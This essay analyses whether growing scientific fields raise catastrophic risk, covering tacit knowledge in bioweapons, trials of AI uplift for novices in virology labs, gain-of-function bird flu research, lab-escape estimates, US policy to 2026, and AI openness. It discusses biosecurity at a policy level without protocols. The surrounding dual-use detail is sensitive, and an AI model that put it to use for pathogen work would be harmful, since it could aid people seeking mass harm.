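Papers leave out tacit knowledge for several reasons. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, describe expert judgement that people could write down but usually don't, physical skills such as muscle memory, and knowledge that exists only in a team's coordinated work. A perfect written protocol would supply some of the judgement and little of the rest. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that people acquire laboratory skills through hands-on mentorship.

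In the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the virologist Michael Imperiale argues that nobody can learn from a textbook alone how to work out why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it. Experienced scientists have seen many failures, but a novice who follows the same instructions may not know whether the materials, the equipment or the instructions are at fault.

Past weapons programmes seem to support the objection. According to *Bioweapons*, an online research summary, the Soviet Union's programme employed between 30,000 and 40,000 people. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had a budget of $1 billion and scientists with doctorates, but could not successfully deploy anthrax or botulinum toxin. The sect's failure suggests that money and education are not enough. It is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because a group can also fail through poor materials,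 bad organisation or difficulty spreading an agent it has made.

If the objection is right, it changes the calculation about combined results. If one of the five pieces is a skill that no paper can teach, someone without that skill has zero chance of completing the set from published work, however large the field becomes.

### A growing field also trains people

But a field produces skilled people as well as papers. Its students and technicians work beside experienced scientists and get mentorship that people who only read the papers lack. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. About 7,500 students a year compete in iGEM, an international contest to engineer biological systems, and some of them are still at school.

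Jia and colleagues also think people exaggerate the barrier by treating all tacit knowledge as equally hard to acquire. They estimate that learning basic manual techniques takes days with supervision or weeks without it, learning to run a full protocol reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

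This last claim matters most, and it is hard to reconcile with Imperiale's view that troubleshooting is essential. If Jia and colleagues are right, hundreds of thousands of people already have the necessary skills, and the main protection is their intentions and limited access to materials. On Imperiale's view, the number would be much smaller, though it would still grow with the field. Counting degrees cannot settle how many people have the skills, because most biology graduates have never handled a dangerous pathogen.

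Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also argue that belief in the barrier creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His success shows that a determined individual can sometimes acquire practical skills outside a professional laboratory. It is weaker evidence about biology, where living materials may fail for reasons that don't arise in chemistry, and we can't tell from one success how many people tried and gave up.

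### Can AI supply the missing skill?

AI systems might also guide novices who lack a mentor. They already do well on written tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties.

AI also helps novices with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices using AI did better than novices with only the internet, and better than experts on some tasks. According to Chan and colleagues, the AI users were 4.16 times more accurate than the internet-only group across eight sets of tasks.

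However, people do not always get the full benefit of AI help. The Hindustan Times describes results from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 difficult troubleshooting questions. Leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, and novices with AI help scored 28%. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% without a human, so the novices would have done much better by submitting those models' answers.

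*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices in an actual laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that modelled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters switched off, and gave the other 76 only the internet. Both groups received training only in laboratory safety.

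Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). These results show no sign of a benefit from AI, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. They calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

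Some of the other results favoured AI. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the steps of most tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled the chance of success, had no effect or lowered it.

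Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group succeeded without one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Some tacit knowledge may be much easier to convey in a public video than in a journal article, which weakens the objection for basic skills. The very low success rate on the full set of core tasks suggests that the objection still applies to longer and more complicated work.

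The trial was also easier than a real attempt in important ways. Participants had an equipped laboratory and materials, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because models and the tools built around them keep improving.

More recently, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers at SecureBio and RAND, questioned whether poor laboratory skills explain the failures. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they examined the AI group's notebooks and conversations for one task, choosing and joining pieces of DNA. The original data suggested that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the right pieces. Only 12 of them succeeded, so it looked as if most had failed at the practical work.

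However, many participants had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and four more used the wrong method. The other 29 had plans that could have worked. The 12 successes are 41% of that group, but only 21% of the original 56. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that incorrect AI advice held people back, as well as a lack of hands-on skill. They acknowledge that those with bad plans might have failed at the practical stage anyway. The people who chose correctly may also have already been more capable, in which case 41% is too high an estimate for everyone else.

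These findings partly support people who doubt that AI can replace experience. According to an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, novices cannot judge whether AI guidance is accurate, and even perfect instructions would not give them laboratory skills. The trial's participants seem to have followed bad advice without recognising it. But spotting errors matters less as they become rarer, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. They think future trials could find a larger benefit. I think that is plausible, but testing it would require another trial with novices and newer models, because a model that answers the same questions better will not necessarily help novices do better laboratory work.

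Automation could also reduce the need for such skills. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments and operate the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, with no cells or animals, and Turner notes that they do not show that a novice could do dangerous work. But the person requesting an experiment no longer needs all the skills required to perform it. The people who run the laboratory supply many of those skills, so its safety depends partly on whose requests they accept.

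## Has the growth of research on dangerous pathogens raised the risk?

Research on dangerous pathogens is the clearest case of a government deliberately enlarging a field. In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and politicians, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a federal funder of infection research, thought the attack had exposed a shortage of secure laboratories for developing treatments and vaccines. According to *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*, a 2007 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, the government responded by funding more research and more laboratories, especially at universities.

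### How much the field grew

High-containment laboratories operate at biosafety level 3 or 4, the two strictest levels. GAO found that the United States had five level 4 laboratories before the attacks and 15 by 2007, though the 15 include at least one that was only planned. Level 3 laboratories are much more common. The Scientist reports that 1,362 had registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2008.

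Funding also grew. *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, NIAID's account of its own work, mentions at least 60 major initiatives in fiscal years 2002 to 2004, including eight regional research centres and the construction of 11 containment laboratories. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* puts the government's investment in civilian biodefence research after 2001 at around $79 billion, excluding any classified work.

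The growth in the number of people with access to dangerous pathogens is harder to measure. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, 10,639 American workers had approval in 2010 to handle "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government regulates most closely. No comparable figure exists for the years before the attacks. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* explains that Congress had regulated transfers of these agents since 1996 but did not restrict who could have access to them until 2001. The new restrictions may also have driven some people out of the work, so the number of laboratories is better evidence of growth than the number of approved staff.

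The letters were not the only cause of the expansion. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) says that it began in the 1990s and accelerated after 2001. Individual agencies built what they thought they needed without a government-wide strategy, which GAO considered understandable in an emergency. But the 2013 report found that the government still had no assessment of how many such laboratories the country needed. Without one, the government could not weigh the danger of another laboratory against the protection it might provide. The Scientist also notes that no single agency was responsible for safety in all the laboratories.

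### The anthrax letters and the people with access

More laboratories could improve defences against an attack. They could also make one more likely by supplying an attacker with materials or training, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* pointed out in 2009.

In August 2008, the FBI alleged that a scientist at the U.S. Army's infectious disease institute had carried out the anthrax letter attacks alone. GAO observed that the allegation raised new concerns about misuse by insiders. The scientist had died shortly before, so the case never went to trial.

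As part of its evidence, the FBI matched unusual genetic variants in the spores from the letters to a flask of anthrax in the scientist's keeping. In 2011, a National Academies committee reviewed this scientific work and found the match consistent with the FBI's account but less conclusive than the Justice Department had claimed. It decided that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee did not assess the rest of the investigation, so its doubts about the genetic evidence do not clear the suspect.

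If the FBI was right, someone working in biodefence research carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, which led the government to expand that research. The attacks happened before most of the expansion, so the expansion cannot have caused them. One case is also not enough to estimate how often insiders turn to violence. If each person's chance of doing so stayed the same, tripling the number of people with access would roughly triple the risk. Laws passed after the attacks probably lowered that chance by excluding some people, though nobody knows by how much.

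### The bird flu experiments

Ten years after the letters, the argument moved from existing pathogens to ones that researchers had altered. The H5N1 bird flu virus killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it in the early 2000s, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, set out to find genetic markers of spread among mammals so that health officials could watch for them in wild viruses. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* describes how both teams created viruses that do not exist in nature and that spread more easily in mammals. Fouchier's virus passed through the air between ferrets, which virologists often use as stand-ins for people.

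When the teams tried to publish, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), asked them to wait while it examined the security implications, because it feared that the details would help somebody make a weapon. Early in 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted more than eight months. The board withdrew its objection in March after considering revised manuscripts, and *Nature* and *Science* published the two papers in May and June.

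The board could have controlled only part of the information. Fouchier had already announced his result at a conference in Malta (Doherty and Thomas, 2012, *Dangerous for ferrets*). Withholding the papers would have protected the data, but researchers in the field already knew that the experiment had worked, and many people outside it learned this from the controversy.

Doherty and Thomas add that other researchers seemed to have attempted something similar and failed. Two teams succeeded at about the same time, which suggests that stopping only one would have made little difference. But *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that both projects were subcontracts under a single NIH award, so the discoveries were less independent than they seem, and one funder's decision could have affected both.

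The work continued to spread after publication. Twenty-two virologists wrote to *Science* and *Nature* announcing their interest in similar experiments on H7N9, another bird flu virus. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, took this as a sign of wider interest in such work and noted that no international rules existed for deciding whether it should go ahead. By 2017, 14 laboratories were studying bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*. The published papers may have encouraged some of them, but H7N9 had begun infecting people in 2013, which gave virologists a separate reason to study it.

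### The chance of an accident

Every laboratory that handles such a virus could let it escape, even if the laboratory was designed to contain it. *Modeling the effects of routine screening* counts more than 50 documented accidents between 1975 and 2016 that exposed people to high-consequence pathogens. They include a smallpox outbreak linked to a laboratory in Birmingham, England, in the late 1970s, and three outbreaks of SARS linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. These events killed few people in total, and most of the exposures did not involve altered viruses.

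In 2014, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated how often an escape from a laboratory might start a pandemic. Using accident records from biosafety level 3 laboratories, they put the chance that a worker would become infected at about 0.2% per laboratory per year. They put the chance that one infection with a transmissible flu virus would spread around the world at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying these gives a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year.

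They thought such a pandemic might kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Daniel Rozell, in a summary that *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes, converts this to an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Both figures correspond to the 0.1% chance. With the 0.01% chance, the low end would be 200.

The risk grows with both laboratories and years. Using the formula for independent chances, the estimate gives the following probabilities of at least one pandemic:

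| Laboratories | Years | At 0.01% per laboratory-year | At 0.1% per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 14 | 1 | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| 14 | 10 | 1.4% | 13% |
| 28 | 10 | 2.8% | 24% |
| 14 | 50 | 6.8% | 50% |

A risk that looks negligible for one laboratory in one year becomes serious for a modest group of laboratories working for decades. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) made this point about a moderate-sized programme in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They applied a principle from the Nuremberg Code, a set of rules for medical research on people, that scientists should run an experiment that endangers human life only if the humanitarian benefits are large enough and safer methods could not provide them.

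These figures apply only to laboratories working with a virus that could cause a pandemic. Applying a 0.1% chance to all 1,362 American level 3 laboratories would imply a 74% probability of a laboratory-made pandemic every year, which is far too high. Most of those laboratories study pathogens that spread poorly between people or are already common. On this estimate, the few laboratories that took up modified bird flu could add more pandemic risk than the hundreds that opened for other purposes.

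### Why Fouchier's estimate is so much lower

Fouchier started from the same data but argued that his laboratory's experiments, with the special precautions it took, would cause a pandemic about once every 33 billion years. That rate is 3 million to 33 million times lower than the range Lipsitch and Inglesby gave for one laboratory. At Fouchier's rate, 14 equally safe laboratories working for ten years would have about a one in 240 million chance of starting a pandemic, so growth in the field would add very little risk.

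The estimates differ partly in the chance that a worker becomes infected. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the past record of level 3 laboratories in general. Fouchier thought this record was a poor guide to the risk at a purpose-built facility with extra equipment and specially trained staff. His objection has merit, because an average over many laboratories must overstate the risk at the safest ones.

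Records of laboratory infections are also hard to interpret. Using NIAID data, Lipsitch and Inglesby made a second estimate, a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of a pandemic per full-time worker per year. A laboratory with ten workers would then have a chance of up to 6% a year, about 50 times their estimate per laboratory. The NIAID data implied about one infection per 100 worker-years, but national figures suggest fewer. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape* reports that the CDC received 639 reports of possible releases of select agents between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infected workers, none of whom died or infected anyone else. If about 10,600 people had access throughout, that is one infection per 6,800 worker-years or so. But many people with approval may rarely handle live pathogens, and some infections probably go unreported.

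Fouchier and his critics also disagree about what happens after an infection. His laboratory vaccinated its staff and had plans to isolate and treat anyone exposed, which should reduce the chance that a worker would pass the virus on. Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on models of how an outbreak would spread from one case, and gave these measures less weight.

The size of the gap depends mostly on whether precautions fail independently. Four precautions that each fail one time in 50 would together cut the risk by a factor of about 6 million if their failures were unrelated. But suppose one infected worker in 1,000 does not notice the exposure or hides it. Nobody would isolate or treat that worker, so the precautions that depend on knowing about the exposure would all fail together. Those precautions could not cut the risk by more than a factor of 1,000, no matter how many there were.

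There is strong reason to doubt Fouchier's 33-billion-year figure. It assumes that no overlooked failure is likelier than the ones he counted, and three SARS escapes in about a year make it hard to be confident of that. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range may still be wrong for Fouchier's laboratory, since their upper figure could be much too high for a careful group. That possibility is less reassuring for a growing field, because not every new laboratory will match the precautions of the most careful one.

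Other analysts have reached intermediate figures. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated that accidents in this kind of research in the United States have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four, assuming that a quarter of the relevant research is American. This gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance each year of a pandemic from such research worldwide.

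Both multiplications are rough. Gryphon Scientific judged misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents, but there are no records of misuse comparable to those for accidents. The factor of four assumes that foreign laboratories are as safe as American ones. Without misuse, the worldwide range would be 0.008% to 0.4% a year, which overlaps with the 0.14% to 1.4% that Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply for 14 laboratories. The two analyses agree too loosely to settle the size of the risk, but together they make it hard to dismiss.

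### What the expansion produced

People who defend the growth of the field can point to what it produced. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* reports that the government had by then added 11 new products to its emergency stockpile under Project BioShield, a programme to buy drugs and vaccines against such threats, and that companies had about 80 more in development. *Anthrax revisited* lists the defences now available against an anthrax attack, including vaccines, antitoxins and several effective antibiotics, along with better surveillance and more laboratory capacity. According to NIAID, researchers had also sequenced the genomes of all the agents it considered most dangerous and developed new animal models for testing drugs.

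Some of these defences also help against natural outbreaks, since a laboratory that can diagnose unfamiliar infections is useful whatever their cause. But the number of products is weak evidence of lives saved. Most of the stockpile is held in case of attacks that have not happened again, and nobody can tell whether better defences deterred them or such attacks are just rare.

This defence supports some kinds of growth better than others. Anthrax vaccines did not come from experiments that made viruses more transmissible, so defenders of those experiments have to show that knowing how a virus might change helps people prepare. *Ferrets as Models for Influenza Virus Transmission Studies and Pandemic Risk Assessments* (Belser, Barclay and colleagues, 2018) describes how laboratories use tests in ferrets to judge whether a new flu virus could start a pandemic. The paper, which Fouchier co-wrote,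 was prompted partly by differences in methods and results between laboratories, which limit how much health officials can learn from a single experiment. Testing a virus that is already circulating also adds less danger than creating one that is not, so the value of testing existing viruses does not automatically justify creating new ones.

### What the security rules cost

*Pathogen Security* reports that two scientists, Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, suggested that the laws restricting access to select agents might delay research on treatments and leave society more vulnerable. If they were right, the government was expanding the field and slowing it at the same time.

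Dias and colleagues (2010) counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the select agent laws, and compared their authors with researchers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws did not cover. The field grew after 2002, with more papers a year, more new authors and more institutions working together, but author turnover was higher than in the comparison group. The largest change was in the number of papers per million dollars of American funding, which fell to between a half and a fifth of its earlier level.

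The rules are one plausible explanation for the higher cost, because laboratories had to pay for security, record-keeping and approvals. Another is crowding, since when a government puts billions of dollars into a small field within a few years, much of the money goes to buildings and inexperienced staff, and output may lag behind even without new rules. Both would lower the number of papers per dollar, so that figure can't be used to tell them apart. The study shows more clearly that the rules did not shrink the field. They may have made access safer and slowed individual projects, but the extra money more than made up for any loss of output.

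### American policy up to late 2026

For most of this period, American policy on altered pathogens was meant to screen individual projects rather than limit the field. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause initially stopped 18 studies. NIH lifted it in December 2017, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing such projects one at a time.

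In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy that covered dual-use research of concern and, as a separate category, pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. According to NIH, it also extended oversight to many more agents. Before the policy could have much effect, President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025 that paused dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days, as the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)* explains. NIH then ended support for such projects in countries of concern or with poor oversight, and suspended the rest.

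The U.S. government released the replacement policy, dated 20 July 2026, on 28 July, more than ten months late. The policy bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research and sends borderline projects to an independent review body. Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of named pathogens, whereas this one applies to any biological agent if the likely outcome is dangerous enough. It also covers the creation of mirror organisms, which would be made of mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules.

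Researchers must now certify in writing whether a proposal falls under the policy, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the certifications that it does not. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly seems to meet the definition of dangerous research must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

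The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the ban and read it as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The American Society for Microbiology objected that stopping some of this research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. One of its officers told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should instead spend more on safe facilities and training. That spending would enlarge the field and make each experiment safer, so its effect on the total risk would depend on which change was bigger.

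Even some supporters of stricter rules worry that the wording is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Whether work is banned or reviewable depends on whether a listed outcome is a "substantial risk" or only has a "non-trivial likelihood", and the policy gives no number for either phrase. Lipsitch and Fouchier would probably classify the same experiment differently.

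The ban had not been fully implemented by mid-November 2026. Funding agencies had until 17 November to publish their instructions. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), all the projects NIH had flagged remain on hold until the agency has its own requirements in place. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still advised institutions to wait for guidance. A separate NIH draft, *Request for Comment* (2026), would extend the agency's biosafety rules from genetic engineering to all biohazards.

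Privately funded research remains the largest gap in the US policy. Universities that receive federal life sciences funds must report privately funded work of this kind, but the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the government acknowledges a new law would be needed to end such research at every American institution. The policy also sets no limit on the number of high-containment laboratories and does not require the national assessment that GAO found missing in 2013.

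## Has open publication brought dangerous AI closer?

Governments deliberately expanded pathogen research, whereas AI research grew mainly with company funding. For years those companies published most of what they learned, but they have since stopped publishing much of it. AI therefore provides evidence on both whether openness makes a field grow and whether publishing less makes it safer. In this section, "dangerous" AI means systems that could help someone carry out a serious attack or that their developers might fail to control.

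### How open papers enlarged the field

In June 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper by eight researchers, most of them at Google, described a new design for neural networks called the transformer. Earlier language systems mostly read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer learns which comparisons between words matter and compares all the words at once, so developers can divide the training among many chips and build much larger models. The researchers trained their largest model in three and a half days on eight graphics chips, and released their code. A year later OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, used the design in its first GPT model (the T stands for transformer). Later in 2018, Google published another transformer, BERT, and let anyone download the trained model.

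In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that models improve predictably as they grow. They measured a model's loss, L, which is how badly it predicts the next word, against C, the amount of computing used to train it. If developers divide the computing well between a larger model and more text, then roughly

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

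Ten times as much computing cuts the loss by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is 0.89. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much. But even small falls in loss went along with large gains in what models could do. A company could also now estimate the loss of a bigger model before paying for it. Four months later OpenAI published GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as its predecessor.

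AI developers have built on their rivals' published research. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that developers had been training their models on too little text, and that a model trained on more text could outperform one four times its size. Meta's paper on its first Llama models, published in February 2023, cites that finding as an inspiration for their training. Meta offered the Llama weights only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them within about a week. By mid-March, a group at Stanford had trained the smallest Llama model to follow instructions for less than $600.

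All of these steps are documented, because the papers cite one another, but the effect on the size of the field is an inference. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, rose from 3,240 in 2017 to 21,575 in 2025, or about 27% a year. But they had already been growing by about 23% a year since 2013, so the transformer did not obviously change the trend. Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, counted about 102,000 AI papers in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023. Neither series measures the number of researchers, who may each be writing more papers. Cheaper chips and heavy investment would also have drawn people in, regardless of what Google published.

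Some of the growth came from a product launch rather than a paper. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with a blog post. According to CNBC, the launch surprised Meta and made it urgent for the company to put more resources into language models. Former employees said that Meta then moved computing resources and staff from its long-term research unit, FAIR, to the group building products. The launch worked much like an attention hazard, since competitors could see from ChatGPT's popularity what kind of product to pursue, but not how to build it.

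The records therefore support the fairly modest claim that open papers shaped the systems rival companies built and probably saved those companies time. Nobody knows how much later today's most capable systems would have arrived without those papers, because there is no way to observe what would have happened if Google had kept the transformer to itself.

### GPT-2

OpenAI made an early attempt to slow this process in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and phishing, so it withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It published a paper and a version less than a tenth of the size. It then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, a procedure it called staged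 release.

Many researchers objected. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping GPT-2, spreading fear and making the work impossible to reproduce. Newspapers ran headlines about an AI too dangerous to release, which probably drew more attention to the model than the paper alone would have.

Others soon built similar models. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had trained his own version and would release it, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. On 22 August, just over six months after OpenAI's announcement, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model of the same size. They had adapted code from another group's public release and trained the model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, because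 Leahy's restraint made no difference once someone else judged release reasonable.

The release was a case of the curse only if it did harm, and there is little sign that it did. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by its research partners, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the half-size version that OpenAI had released in August. OpenAI seems to have overestimated the danger of this model. That is weak evidence about the value of staged release for later models, which can do more harm and cost far more to copy.

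### The companies stop publishing

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and kept its weights private, but the GPT-3 paper described the model's design, size and training data. OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 in March 2023. It left the model's size, training data, and training methods and hardware out of the technical report, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay its most commercially important papers on generative AI by six months.

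In May 2025, CNBC described the same change across Silicon Valley, where companies that had once shared their breakthroughs with academics and rivals were focusing on products instead. Google released Gemini 2.5, its most powerful model at the time, and for weeks provided no model card, a document that explains how a model works and what its limits and dangers are.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index concluded that developers now disclose least about their most advanced models and reveal little about how they train them, according to an Axios report relayed by A News. A separate Stanford-led project, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may be because the 2025 edition added new questions and assessed some secretive companies for the first time.

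Companies that keep secrets for commercial reasons will hide whatever would help a competitor. Some of this information is also dangerous, such as a more efficient way to train a powerful model. But withholding a model card doesn't prevent misuse, and it makes the model harder for outsiders to assess.

### What still spreads

Secrecy has not kept capable models out of public hands for long. Four well-known closed models illustrate how much the delay can vary:

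| Closed model | Announced | Similar model that anyone could download | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Gokaslan and Cohen's version, August 2019 | 6 months |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | BLOOM, July 2022 | 25 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 16 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

The models in these pairs are only loosely similar. BLOOM, which an international group of researchers built, was closer to GPT-3 in size than in quality, while the models in the last two pairs had comparable test scores. Even so, the gaps weren't consistently shorter when OpenAI published more. GPT-3 came with a detailed paper and took about two years to match, probably because few organisations could afford to train anything so large. OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1, which works through a problem step by step before answering,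 and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model within about four months. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, selling access to a model can itself help competitors copy it.

In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model*, 2026). The two estimates measure different things, but both suggest that a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model could be available for anyone to download within about a year.

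Ideas also move between companies. After DeepSeek published R1, Meta built some of its techniques into the Llama 4 models it released in April 2025, former employees told CNBC. Other employees left FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, to start companies or join rivals, taking tacit knowledge that papers leave out. Competition can also drive progress across the field even when companies reveal nothing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards responsible practices, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

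Companies still publish some of what their closed models discover. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Outsiders can build on the mathematics without access to the model. A 2017 paper showed rivals how to build a better AI system, but these manuscripts contain mostly mathematics, along with evidence that an AI system can produce it.

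The next month, Anthropic published a result with a clearer dual use. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* describes four papers based on the work of unreleased Claude models. One contains a method that would, in theory, let quantum computers solve some of the mathematical problems behind two encryption standards faster than before. It is faster only with keys far larger than anyone uses, and is much slower than existing attacks at practical sizes. Anthropic showed drafts to outside cryptographers and the American government before putting the papers online.

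This looks like a good decision. Banks and governments have only begun to adopt the standards, so a weakness is easier to deal with now than in ten years. The papers also don't give attackers a working method. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, describes the damage to the underlying mathematics as slight. But one group of cryptographers that assessed the method expects others to improve it soon. The papers could then become a piece of the kind of puzzle discussed earlier.

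### Growth inside one company

Closed weights mainly reduce the risk from customers, because a company that keeps its model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Those controls do less to prevent accidents and misjudgements within the company, where research can now grow without new papers or employees.

Anthropic has reported that about 30,000 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, run at once on its main research platform. This is a form of field growth, though it is not equivalent to adding 30,000 scientists, because an agent may be doing anything from a small chore to a substantial experiment.

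METR investigated how AI help was affecting the pace of Anthropic's AI development for 11 weeks and reported its findings in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate on a combined index of test scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change, and attributed most of it to help from AI. People still directed the research, mostly using the models as assistants.

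Employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive. If that were accurate, crowding would be substantial. If output grows as N^k, as assumed earlier, a 12-fold increase in effective labour that produces 1.9 times the progress gives a k of about 0.26. Doubling labour again would then speed up progress by only about 20%.

However, that calculation could easily be wrong. The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls and interviews about the latest model, while the estimated rate of progress covers a whole year in which most of the work used weaker models. People also misjudge their own productivity. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. If the true gain at Anthropic is much smaller than 12-fold, k is higher and further automation would add more. METR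 saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

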